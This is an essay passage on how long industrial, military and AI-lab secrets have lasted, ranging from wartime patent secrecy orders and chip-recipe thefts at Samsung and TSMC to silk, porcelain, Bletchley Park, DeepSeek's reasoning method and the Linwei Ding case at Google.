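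Most of these inventions were officially secret for a few years at most. Secrecy orders delayed patents filed in 1940 or 1941 by about two and a half years on average. Gross leaves the bomb project's patents out of his main analysis. Of the other sealed applications he could identify that later became patents, 93 percent were patented by 1950 and 99 percent by 1960. Two on cryptography were not patented until 2000. These percentages leave out applications that inventors abandoned and any that are still secret.

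Because the secrecy orders ended together, an invention sealed in 1940 stayed hidden for years longer than one sealed in 1945. Gross used this difference to measure how secrecy affected later work, comparing each group with unsealed patents from the same field and year. Among inventors who had no wartime research contract with the government, sealed patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by later inventions than those from 1940. Most of the difference came from inventions filed three or four years afterwards, and then it faded. Longer secrecy seems to have reduced follow-up work for a few years, but not permanently. Gross found no such effect for government contractors, who could get permission to share what they knew.

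He also searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. Almost none of the terms from sealed patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they were as common as terms from patents that were not sealed. Some firms that had received many secrecy orders stopped patenting in the affected fields until at least 1960, although they may have been keeping their inventions secret instead of inventing less.

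These results are relevant to $r$, the chance that outsiders discover a secret independently. Compulsory secrecy hid finished inventions and also slowed the people who would have built on them. A government may therefore gain more time by hiding a whole field than by hiding a single result, though this also slows its own inventors.

Gross tested whether the inventions had stayed out of view by tracing 1,143 new word stems from the titles of wartime patents through other patents and the books Google has scanned. Words from sealed patents were no more common than other new words before 1945, but their use jumped that year and stayed high. An earlier version of his study, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), includes "radar", "penicillin" and "fission" among the examples.

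This is good evidence that the American public read little about these subjects during the war, but much weaker evidence that enemies did not know about them. German engineers had their own radar and their own word for it, and Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in a journal in 1929. Scanned books would not include a German agent's reports. Military classification and censorship were also in force, so the orders may be only partly responsible for how little the public read.

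The US patent office still issues secrecy orders. It must impose one whenever the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the office's counts, most recently for the end of fiscal year 2024.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted |
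|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 |

Officials lifted 81 orders in these five years, or about one in 370 each year. At that rate, most of the orders would still be in force a century from now. This rate covers only authorised releases. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether anyone had patented the inventions released in 2018, the patent office had no record of any such patents. The owners may have decided by then that the inventions were not worth the fee.

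### Twelve handwritten pages from Samsung

South Korean courts have recently examined the theft of a chipmaking process in unusual detail. Making a memory chip takes hundreds of steps, and the process recipe lists the settings for each. In early 2016 Samsung began mass-producing 18-nanometre DRAM, the working memory of computers, then the most advanced in the world. That September an engineer named Park allegedly copied the recipe by hand onto twelve pages and took them out of the building, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. Park has not stood trial and is the subject of an Interpol notice.

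The pages went to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a new Chinese company that was hiring Samsung staff. Courts have since convicted two of its recruits of using Samsung's technology there. One of them, Kim, led the first phase of CXMT's development work. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* reports that a court first gave him seven years, an appeal court reduced this to six, and the Supreme Court then ordered a retrial. The retrial ended in April 2026 with a sentence of six years and four months, which Kim could still appeal.

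The other, Jeon, oversaw investment in equipment and received about 2.9 billion won ($2 million) from CXMT over six years. Prosecutors charged him together with nine others, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). He denied everything at trial, and a court sentenced him to seven years in April 2026. He confessed on appeal, and the Seoul High Court cut the sentence to five years, partly because he had not worked on the chips himself and had testified in a related case. Others, including the head of CXMT's second phase of development, are still on trial.

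Jeon testified that CXMT's then chief executive called in the Korean employees in late 2016, demanded all the Samsung recipes they had, and threatened to report them to the South Korean government if they refused. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) also reports testimony that the data let the company skip years of research. The reported verdicts do not settle these claims, and Jeon had a reason to blame his superiors and to be useful to prosecutors. CXMT says instead that it started from the patents and documents of Qimonda, a bankrupt German chipmaker.

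If the dates are right, the complete recipe left Samsung about half a year after mass production began, although parts of it would have been several years old. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *"SamsungGate" skandalında casus çalışana 7 yıl hapis* repeats an estimate that Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won, about $1.1 billion, developing the technology. CXMT took between three and seven years to use it, depending on which chip one counts. It was selling slightly coarser memory chips by about 2019, and South Korean prosecutors date its first mass production in the same class as the stolen process to 2023. By 2023 Samsung was making a 12-nanometre generation.

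CXMT had an advantage over the East Germans because it could buy production equipment from the same few foreign suppliers that Samsung used. A list of settings is most useful to a company with the same machines, and Kim's case also involved equipment designs from Samsung's suppliers. Even so, the engineers had to adjust hundreds of steps to work together in a new factory. In April 2026 CXMT was still trying to break into the market for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI chips need. Samsung, its South Korean rival SK Hynix and the American firm Micron dominated that market.

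Engineers routinely take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and Park's notes are an extreme example. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which an employee gave Chinese companies secrets about image sensors while looking for a new job, including at a chip subsidiary of Huawei. The Seoul High Court upheld his 18-month sentence.

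### Two nanometres, and a machine that China cannot buy

In a Taiwanese case, the alleged theft came even earlier in a technology's life. In August 2025, prosecutors charged three former employees of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, with stealing secrets about its 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production late that year. Prosecutors alleged that one of the three, who had moved to the local branch of the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, asked two former colleagues for help, and that they let him photograph confidential material. According to the indictment, the aim was to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would buy more of them for the new process.

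If the accusation is true, outsiders had part of the process before TSMC had sold any chips made with it. But Tokyo Electron does not make chips, and the material could help it to improve a machine for a few of the steps but not to run a 2-nanometre factory. Tokyo Electron said it had dismissed the employee and found no evidence that the information had reached anyone else.

A chipmaker that has both the recipe and the staff may still lack the machines it needs. Manufacturers print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second to make light of a very short wavelength, then directs the light onto the wafer with mirrors polished to within a fraction of a nanometre. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never allowed ASML to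 sell these machines to China.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. Unnamed sources told Reuters that former ASML engineers helped build it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, and that the team also used parts from older ones bought second-hand. No court has examined these claims. It is also unclear how much of the engineers' contribution was stolen, since much of it may have been skill they could not have left behind.

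ASML built its first prototype in 2001, so on this account its lead at that stage was about 24 years. Secrecy explains only part of that lead. For much of the period ASML could not make the technology work reliably, and chips made with it did not reach the market in quantity until 2019. Before then, a rival who stole every drawing would still not have had a machine ready for factory use.

According to Reuters, the Shenzhen prototype could produce the right kind of light but had not made a working chip. The optics were a major obstacle. ASML gets its mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Oberkochen, the West German counterpart of the Jena firm that had ordered chip secrets from the Stasi. The Chinese government wanted the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

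## The secrets that lasted longest

Rivals learn most industrial secrets within a few years, but some secrets supposedly lasted for centuries. People tend to measure these from the invention to the first famous theft, even though other outsiders often had the knowledge much earlier. The usual first example is silk, which in the popular account China guarded for three thousand years on pain of death.

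### Silk

Silk thread comes from the cocoon of *Bombyx mori*, a domesticated moth whose caterpillars eat mulberry leaves. In the popular story, the secret of making silk ended when smugglers brought the moth's eggs to Constantinople in the mid-sixth century. Procopius described this at the time in *The Roman Silk Industry*. The emperor Justinian wanted to stop buying silk from his Persian enemies. Some monks told him that worms made silk, and that the worms would not survive the journey but their eggs would. The monks went back to a country Procopius calls Serinda and returned with eggs.

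China's eastern neighbours had been farming silk for centuries by then. *Comparison of Texts between the Accounts of Han* (Byington and Barnes, 2014) translates a third-century CE Chinese history that describes peoples in southern Korea raising silkworms and weaving fine silk. The same history lists silkworms and mulberry trees among Japan's farm products, according to Samurai Archives' *Wei zhi*. The history gives only the latest possible date for silk farming's arrival in each country. City University of Hong Kong's *On the Road* says that Chinese migrants had taken silk farming to Korea by the end of the third century BCE, and a Japanese government text, MLIT's *Silk in Japan Before 1868*, dates its arrival in Japan to about the same time.

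A discovery announced in July 2026 suggests that silk farming spread west even earlier. Washington University in St. Louis' *Silkworm cultivation predated the Silk Road in southern Central Asia* (2026) describes three cocoons, about 4,000 years old, from Sapalli Tepe, a Bronze Age site in Uzbekistan. Proteins in the silk identify the moth as *Bombyx mori*. The journalist Tom Metcalfe reports that archaeologists think people in central China began farming it between 5,000 and 4,100 years ago, so the knowledge may have taken between 100 and 1,000 years to reach Central Asia. The excavators also found charcoal from mulberry trees, which are not native to the region, making it less likely that a traveller simply brought the cocoons there.

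Silk farming then seems to have died out there. Wu (2023), in *Mapping Byzantine Sericulture in the Global Transfer of Technology*, finds no convincing evidence of it in Sogdiana, a little further north, before the eighth century CE. When Sogdian envoys came to Constantinople around 570 to sell silk, they were surprised to see the emperor's silkworms. So this part of Central Asia may have had no silk farming for more than 2,500 years after the cocoons at Sapalli Tepe. In dry country, mulberry trees take six to eight years to yield leaves in quantity, and much longer to yield a full crop. A war or a few bad seasons could therefore have ended the practice without any Chinese effort to keep it secret.

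The best-known evidence for a Chinese export ban is a legend from Khotan, an oasis kingdom in what is now western China. Aurel Stein's *Ancient Khotan* retells it from the writings of Xuanzang, a seventh-century Buddhist pilgrim. A Chinese ruler had forbidden anyone to take mulberry seeds or silkworm eggs across the frontier. The king of Khotan asked to marry a Chinese princess and warned her to bring her own supply if she wanted silk robes. She hid seeds and eggs in the lining of her headdress, which the chief of the frontier guards didn't dare to search.

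City University of Hong Kong dates the smuggling to around 440, but Wu dates Khotan's silk farming to before the third century. That would mean Xuanzang was writing at least four centuries after the event, if it happened at all. Wu adds that the "eastern kingdom" in Xuanzang's text may have been the small nearby state of Loulan rather than China. The Chinese historian Sun Ji, quoted in *A history wrapped in pure silk* (Zhao, 2018), thinks that China's rulers rarely tried to stop the methods from spreading and more often encouraged it. Zhao wrote the article for a state newspaper, which had reason to favour a story of Chinese generosity, but the early dates in Korea and Japan support Sun's view.

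Europe was also slower to benefit from the smuggling than Procopius suggests. Wu finds no solid evidence of Byzantine silk farming between Justinian's time and the eleventh century, and the empire still imported much of its raw silk in the tenth. The smugglers had also brought an inferior method. Chinese producers killed the insect inside the cocoon with boiling water, salt or sunlight, which left a continuous thread of up to 900 metres. In Khotan, growers let the moth come out first, which broke the thread into short fibres that they had to spin. Byzantine writers were still describing the Khotan method in the twelfth and fourteenth centuries.

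The silk "secret" lasted longest in Europe, where the farming skill, the trees and the better recipe all arrived late. There is little evidence that guards did much to prolong it.

### Porcelain

Potters in northern China were making true porcelain by about the seventh century. They mixed a white clay called kaolin with powdered rock and fired it at around 1,300°C. Korean potters made white porcelain from about the tenth century. Japan began making porcelain in the early seventeenth century, after its armies invaded Korea in the 1590s and brought potters back.

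Europeans owned Chinese porcelain by the fourteenth century but could not tell from a finished bowl what it was made of. Some thought it contained crushed shells. A Medici workshop in Florence produced a passable imitation in the 1570s, using ingredients of glass, and then gave up. Demand rose sharply in the following century, when Dutch ships brought millions of pieces to Europe.

Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, collected porcelain obsessively. He held prisoner a young alchemist, Johann Friedrich Böttger, who had claimed he could make gold. Augustus put him to work with the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who had been heating minerals with large burning lenses to see which ones melted. By January 1708 they had recipes for a white, translucent ceramic body. Europe had been unable to make porcelain for some 1,100 years after the Chinese first did, but Böttger and Tschirnhaus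 needed only a few years of well-funded work. They knew it was possible and had samples to compare with their own, but they did not learn the method from anyone in China.

Augustus then tried to keep the secret himself. He put the factory in a castle at Meissen in 1710 and divided the recipes for the clay and the glaze between different people. In 1719 Samuel Stöltzel, who knew the clay recipe, left for a new factory in Vienna. The next year he damaged the Viennese stock and went back to Meissen, but the Vienna factory kept making porcelain. Other German princes had factories by the 1750s. By then a French Jesuit, François Xavier d'Entrecolles, had also described the Chinese process in two long letters, written in 1712 and 1722 from the porcelain city of Jingdezhen.

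China kept the secret of making porcelain from Europe for eleven centuries. Meissen, in Saxony, kept its own secret for only eleven years, although far fewer people there knew how to make porcelain. Rich employers a few days' ride from Meissen would pay its workers to leave.

### The glassmakers of Murano

In 1291 the Venetian government ordered glass furnaces out of the city to the island of Murano, mainly because of the risk of fire. Having the glassmakers on one island also made them easier to watch. Guild rules forbade them to practise their craft abroad, and later decrees threatened those who left and sometimes their families. The state also rewarded masters for staying by giving them high status and letting their daughters marry noblemen without the children losing their noble rank.

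Around 1450, Murano's glassmakers developed *cristallo*, a glass much clearer than anything else in Europe. Within about a century, emigrants were making Venetian-style glass in Antwerp. In 1575 Elizabeth I gave one of them, Jacopo Verzelini, a 21-year monopoly in London. Antonio Neri, a Florentine priest, published a book of glass recipes in 1612. *Cristallo* therefore stayed secret for a fairly long time, given that hundreds of people knew how to make it, but Venice never stopped the emigration.

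Venice dominated the trade in fine mirrors for longer, from the early sixteenth century until the reign of Louis XIV. His minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert disliked how much French money went to Venice. In 1665 he founded a royal mirror company and had the French ambassador recruit workers from Murano. Venetian agents threatened the men, offered them pardons and wrote to them in their wives' names. Two died suddenly in early 1667, and people suspected poison, though nobody proved it. Most of the others soon went home.

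The Murano glassmakers at Colbert's company tried not to teach their French assistants, and for a while the company struggled. But a glassworks in Normandy was making good mirrors by about 1670, and in 1672 France banned imports from Venice. The French later learned to cast glass in sheets larger than Murano's glassblowers could make.

### A family's forceps

William Chamberlen, a French Protestant surgeon, fled to England in 1569. One of his sons, Peter the Elder, probably invented the modern obstetric forceps, two curved blades that fit around a baby's head so the surgeon can pull the baby out. The family kept the instrument secret. Two people carried it into the house in a huge box with gilded carvings, as though it were a large machine. The Chamberlens sent everyone else out of the room and blindfolded the mother.

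In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen, from a later generation, tried to sell the secret to François Mauriceau, a leading obstetrician in Paris. Mauriceau tested him on a very hard case, a woman with a badly deformed pelvis. Chamberlen worked for hours but could not deliver the baby, and the woman died. Mauriceau did not buy the secret. Some years later Chamberlen reportedly sold all or part of it to the Amsterdam surgeon Roger van Roonhuysen.

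The Chamberlens kept their forceps secret from the public for about a century, or perhaps 130 years if Peter the Elder had them by 1600. Popular accounts overstate this as nearly two centuries. The earliest evidence that any Chamberlen had the forceps is from about 1630. In 1733 Edmund Chapman, a country surgeon, published what he had found out about them, and other English surgeons had used forceps in the 1720s. Around 1720 Jan Palfijn, a surgeon from Ghent, showed a two-bladed instrument of his own in Paris.

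Still, the secret lasted remarkably long, given that a competent blacksmith could have copied the forceps after one good look. Difficult births were common and often fatal, but midwives attended most births and did not normally use instruments. They called a surgeon as a last resort, often to remove a dead child. Few people who could have designed such a tool were trying to, and nobody with money was asking them to. The secret made the Chamberlens rich, but women died because other practitioners did not have the forceps. In 1813 someone found a set of the instruments under a floor in the family's old house in Essex.

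### Greek fire

Byzantine ships first sprayed burning liquid at an Arab fleet in the 670s. The weapon helped save Constantinople from a second Arab attack in 717–718 and destroyed a Russian fleet in 941. In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII instructed his son to tell foreigners who asked for the weapon that an angel had revealed it to Constantine the Great. The son was also to say that fire from heaven had killed an official who once took a bribe for it.

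The Bulgarians captured 36 devices for spraying Greek fire and a supply of the liquid in about 812, but no source describes them using the weapon. The historian Alex Roland argued that Greek fire was a system of fuel, apparatus and trained crews, and that the Byzantines let few people know more than one part. If so, a captured supply of fuel was only part of the secret. Arab forces also had a reasonable substitute in their own petroleum weapons, though historians disagree about how close these came to the original.

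The Byzantines eventually lost Greek fire themselves. No reliable account shows them using it when crusaders took Constantinople in 1204. They may have lost access to suitable oil, or the last people who understood the whole system may have died without successors. Quist jokes in the FAS handbook that the only sure ways to keep a secret are to tell nobody and to use "the Captain Kidd method", after the pirate who in legend killed the men who buried his treasure. If the last experts on Greek fire did die without successors, their deaths had a similar effect by accident. The recipe is still unknown, but a modern navy would have no use for it, and the historian John Haldon built a working approximation of the weapon in 2002.

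### The Coca-Cola formula

John Pemberton, an Atlanta pharmacist, mixed the first Coca-Cola in 1886. The company's owners used the written formula as security for a bank loan in 1919, and the vault that holds it has been on display in a museum since 2011. The company has long encouraged the story that only two or three people know the recipe.

Most of Coca-Cola's recipe is on the label, but the blend of flavourings is secret. Several plausible versions of it have been in print for decades. In 1979 an Atlanta newspaper photographed a page from an old notebook that seemed to contain it. Mark Pendergrast published another version in his 1993 history of the company, after finding it in the company's archive. The company denied that these were the real recipe. But the drink has changed more than once, so they may well have been close to what the company sold when they were written down.

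In January 2026 the YouTube channel LabCoatz released a chemist's recipe for imitating Coca-Cola. He had worked it out over about a year using mass spectrometry, which identifies substances by the mass of their fragments. He said his first attempts tasted slightly wrong because the analysis had missed tannins, which do not evaporate easily. Once he added them, his tasters had trouble telling his drink from Coca-Cola. He could not use the genuine coca-leaf extract because only one American company has permission to import the leaves for it.

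If his recipe is as good as he says, the secret survived for about 140 years mainly because a serious competitor had little to gain from it. PepsiCo could have afforded a mass spectrometer at any time. When a Coca-Cola secretary and two accomplices offered PepsiCo confidential material in 2006, PepsiCo told Coca-Cola, which called the FBI. A competitor with a perfect copy still couldn't sell it as Coca-Cola. Coca-Cola learned how much the name mattered in 1985, when it replaced its drink with one that people had preferred in blind tastings and had to bring the old one back within three months.

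### Ten thousand codebreakers

During the Second World War, the staff at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, read German messages encrypted on the Enigma machine and on more advanced devices. Almost 10,000 people worked there and at its outstations by early 1945, most of them women. Some kept the work secret from their husbands or wives, and the public heard little about it until 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*.

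At the lower of Grimes's two leak rates, a group of 10,000 would have had only about a 30% chance of keeping the secret from 1945 to 1974. The real secret was kept a little less well than the legend suggests. Polish mathematicians had first broken Enigma in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939, and books by a Polish historian and a retired French officer told part of the story in 1967 and 1973. More seriously, John Cairncross, who had passed the British bomb report to Moscow, also worked at Bletchley Park in 1942–43 and gave Soviet intelligence decrypted German messages. The secret lasted perhaps two or three years against the Soviet Union, Britain's main rival for most of those thirty years.

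The British most needed to keep their codebreaking secret from Germany, which never discovered it. German naval officers investigated more than once after losing too many U-boats, but each time they decided that Enigma was safe and blamed radar or spies. In February 1942 the navy added a fourth wheel to its U-boat machines as a precaution, and the British could not read U-boat messages for most of that year. One solid piece of evidence that Enigma had been broken could have led Germany to make similar changes to its other machines. Bletchley's methods left nothing on a battlefield for the Germans to capture, and Allied commanders often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy before attacking it, so that the Germans would think the convoy had been spotted from the air.

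After 1945 almost no outsiders were looking for the secret. Historians could explain the U-boats' defeat by radar and better escorts, with no obvious gap. Each member of staff had also learned very little, so a woman who had spent three years feeding tapes into a machine could have revealed that the work existed, but not how to do it.

### Weapon data after eighty years

American presidents have repeatedly put time limits on ordinary defence secrets. A 1961 order declassified some material automatically after twelve years, and a 1978 order made six years the general rule. Nuclear weapon data have no such limit, and Quist writes that they can "live forever". Some details of the 1945 bombs have officially been secret for more than eighty years.

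Outsiders cannot tell how much of this rivals still don't know. Russia and China have designed their own warheads for decades. If a Russian laboratory made the same discovery as Los Alamos in 1975, it would have classified it too, and each side might still be keeping the same fact from the other. John Coster-Mullen, an American truck driver, reconstructed much of the design of the two wartime bombs from photographs, museum exhibits and interviews. The government would not say how much he had got right. As Wellerstein notes, drawings of a hydrogen bomb's parts now appear in most books about nuclear arms, so the remaining secrets are mostly figures to the fourth or fifth decimal place, the materials, and test results.

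Those details may still matter. In 1998, nineteen years after the principle became public, India announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. Many foreign seismologists thought the explosion was too small, and an Indian scientist who had helped run the tests later agreed. The missing American data might have helped India, but more tests would have helped too.

### What the long-lived secrets have in common

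The table gives rough figures, since nobody counted the holders of most of these secrets.

| Secret and holder | People who knew | How long it lasted | Layer protected | How it ended | Did rivals have reason and means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk farming, China | Millions | 100 to 1,000 years to Central Asia; about 3,000 to Byzantium | Recipe and skill, with eggs and trees | Migrants and smugglers | Reason yes, means poor |
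| Porcelain, China | Tens of thousands | About 300 years to Korea; 1,100 to Europe | Recipe and skill | Captured potters in Japan; independent invention in Saxony | Strong reason only from the 1600s |
| Porcelain, Meissen | A few dozen at most | 11 years | Recipe | A worker left | Yes |
| Clear glass, Venice | Hundreds | About a century | Recipe and skill | Emigrant workers | Yes |
| Forceps, the Chamberlens | One family, perhaps one buyer | 100 to 130 years from the public | Principle | Disclosure and rival designs | Means yes, few were looking |
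| Greek fire, Byzantium | Few knew all of it | Up to about 500 years | Recipe and skill | Lost with its holders | Yes, but they had substitutes |
| Flavouring, Coca-Cola | A few employees | About a century before plausible recipes | Recipe | Old notes and chemical analysis | Means yes, little reason |
| Enigma codebreaking, Britain | About 10,000 | The whole war against Germany; 34 years from the public | Existence | Memoirs; a spy told Moscow early | Germany yes; few after 1945 |
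| Nuclear design details, United States | Tens of thousands with clearances | Over 80 years officially | Detailed recipe | Unknown | Yes, but they have their own designs |

The Chamberlens, Coca-Cola and Bessemer, with his bronze powder, were helped by how few people knew their secrets. Few people knew Meissen's secret too, but one person's departure was enough to spread it. The Chamberlens were also helped because no prince was trying to hire them away, and Coca-Cola because its rivals preferred to sell their own drinks.

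Most of the secrets in the table that lasted for centuries date from times when science moved slowly, which the holder of a secret usually cannot control. Quist says that technical information keeps its value longer in an old, slowly advancing field than in a new one, and he mentions some conventional weapons that became obsolete in about five years. European potters could not reproduce Chinese porcelain while they were guessing at ingredients such as shells, but Europeans succeeded soon after Tschirnhaus began to test minerals systematically.

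A secret also lasts longer if using it reveals little. A finished bowl did not show which clay had gone into it, and the crew of an intercepted U-boat did not know why they had been found. By contrast, the US Air Force could hide the shape of its stealth fighter only as long as it restricted flights to the night.

None of these secrets clearly lasted long while many people knew it and rich, determined rivals sought it. Nuclear design data might be an exception, but the rivals who wanted them most built their own weapons anyway. Many people kept Bletchley Park's secret from Germany, but that contest lasted less than six years. Many people also knew how to make Chinese porcelain, and the secret lasted for centuries, though for most of that time no European ruler was paying anyone to work it out. Venice probably comes closest. It had hundreds of glassmakers and led the mirror trade for about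 150 years, but once Colbert decided that France should make its own mirrors, it took him about seven years.

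## How long AI developers' secrets have lasted

AI companies, unlike the Chamberlens with their forceps, work in a field that changes every few months, and their competitors are rich, read the same papers and hire each other's staff. The companies started hiding their methods only recently. In 2017 Google researchers openly published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method. The record is only a few years long, so it can't show whether anyone could keep an AI secret for decades.

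### Four things to hide

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without knowing how to train one. To steal them, an intruder or insider has to copy a very large file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the company caps outgoing traffic at a thousandth of that speed, the same copy takes about three months.

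An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train or use. It may fit into a few sentences, so capping outgoing network traffic doesn't protect it, and researchers who change jobs inevitably take it with them. Outsiders can also discover it independently, which is practically impossible with a model's weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore lists security for weights and security for algorithmic secrets as separate problems.

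Companies also hide their training data, including the worked solutions and graded answers they pay experts to write. Contractors often serve several AI companies. In June 2025 Business Insider found that one of them, Scale AI, kept confidential instructions from clients such as Google and Meta in documents that anyone with the link could open. A rival can also make similar data by questioning the finished model.

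Engineering practice is the know-how for keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for months. Much of it is tacit, so someone who steals the documents may still need the engineers.

### OpenAI's reasoning method

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It also published graphs showing that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not explain how the training worked, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

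On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with weights that anyone could download, and a paper describing the method. DeepSeek gave a model a problem, such as a maths question, and had it write a group of answers. A simple program checked each one and gave it a reward $r_i$, say 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each answer then got a score relative to the rest of its group:

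$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If one answer in four is right, the right one scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. According to the paper, the score of a version trained only this way rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on a hard American school mathematics competition.

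| Date | Event | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Reuters reports on an OpenAI project called Q* | OpenAI may have a new way to solve maths problems |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | It works, and the principle in outline |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek offers a preview of its own reasoning model | A second company can do it |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 and its method | A usable recipe |

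The recipe for reasoning models became public a little over four months after OpenAI showed that they worked, but OpenAI had the secret before then. If Q* was an early version of the same work, as later press reports suggested, OpenAI had kept part of the recipe secret for at least fourteen months.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek did much of the work itself. It published the scoring formula in February 2024, seven months before o1. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released a paper on its own reasoning model on the same day as R1. Within days, researchers at Berkeley spent about $30 on computing to reproduce the basic effect in a small model that played a number game. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI has not published its own method, so outsiders cannot tell how closely DeepSeek's matches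 it.

DeepSeek also had a strong hint from OpenAI, whose graphs showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked and that more of it helped. Researchers had publicly tried related ideas for years without knowing which were worth a large training run. The graphs showed them where to use their chips, much as the American test in the Pacific encouraged Soviet physicists to start again on the hydrogen bomb.

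The remaining explanation is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that DeepSeek used American models to train both R1 and V3, the model on which it built R1. But at least eight of the twelve American models it lists for DeepSeek came out after R1's first release, so they could only have helped with later versions. The list also doesn't include o1.

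In the peer-reviewed version of its paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek denied having deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. It said it had stopped collecting V3's basic training data in July 2024, before o1 existed, though some of the web pages it had collected contained text written by OpenAI's models. Whether or not the company's account is accurate, o1's answers did not reveal how OpenAI had trained it, and the Berkeley group got the method to work without them. The method seems to have become public through independent invention with a strong hint, though copied answers may have improved the finished product.

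### Three or four months behind

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one capability score and measures how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match closed models' scores. The average lag was about three months up to late 2025 and about four months in 2026. Other methods have given longer lags. An Epoch comparison from November 2024 found a lag of about a year, and Lbath and colleagues found one of about eight months on tests of security skills.

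This lag measures how long rivals take to match a released model's performance, though people sometimes treat it as the time an AI secret lasts. Suppose a company finds a training method in January and releases a model built with it in September. A rival matches the model's score the following January using a different method. The lag is four months, but the company has kept its method secret for a year, and the rival still doesn't know it.

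A gap in scores between developers can also last longer than the secret behind it, because a group that has read every detail of a method may need another year to get enough chips to use it. Other secrets leave no gap in scores. If a company learns to train the same model for half the money, its scores may not change, and outsiders may see only a lower price, as Bessemer's rivals did with his bronze powder.

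Test scores can also overstate a model's ability, because a developer can train it on the kinds of problem that the tests contain. The model may then match a closed one on the tests but do worse at other work. Releasing a model's weights also does not reveal everything about how it was made. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of the training, but not the training data or all of the code.

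### What thieves and leakers have taken

The best-documented theft from an AI company mostly involved engineering practice. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card for moving data quickly between them. The stolen trade secrets fell into seven categories, none of which included any model's weights.

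According to the original indictment, he copied text into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his account. Google found the uploads only around the end of 2023, after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of his own company. By then the first files had been in his account for about nineteen months. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he wrote for that company, which said "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

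A jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains. The theft counts stood, and on 1 September he received a sentence of 12 months minus one day, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Both sides are appealing. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the United States imposed sanctions on his company and four other Chinese firms that October.

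The courts have established that the documents left Google, but it's unclear whether anyone used them to build anything. Ding's company was an early-stage start-up. A design for a supercomputer made of Google's chips would be hard to use without those chips, although its software and networking ideas might apply to other hardware.

In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI had told its employees but not the public, which learned of the theft more than a year after it happened.

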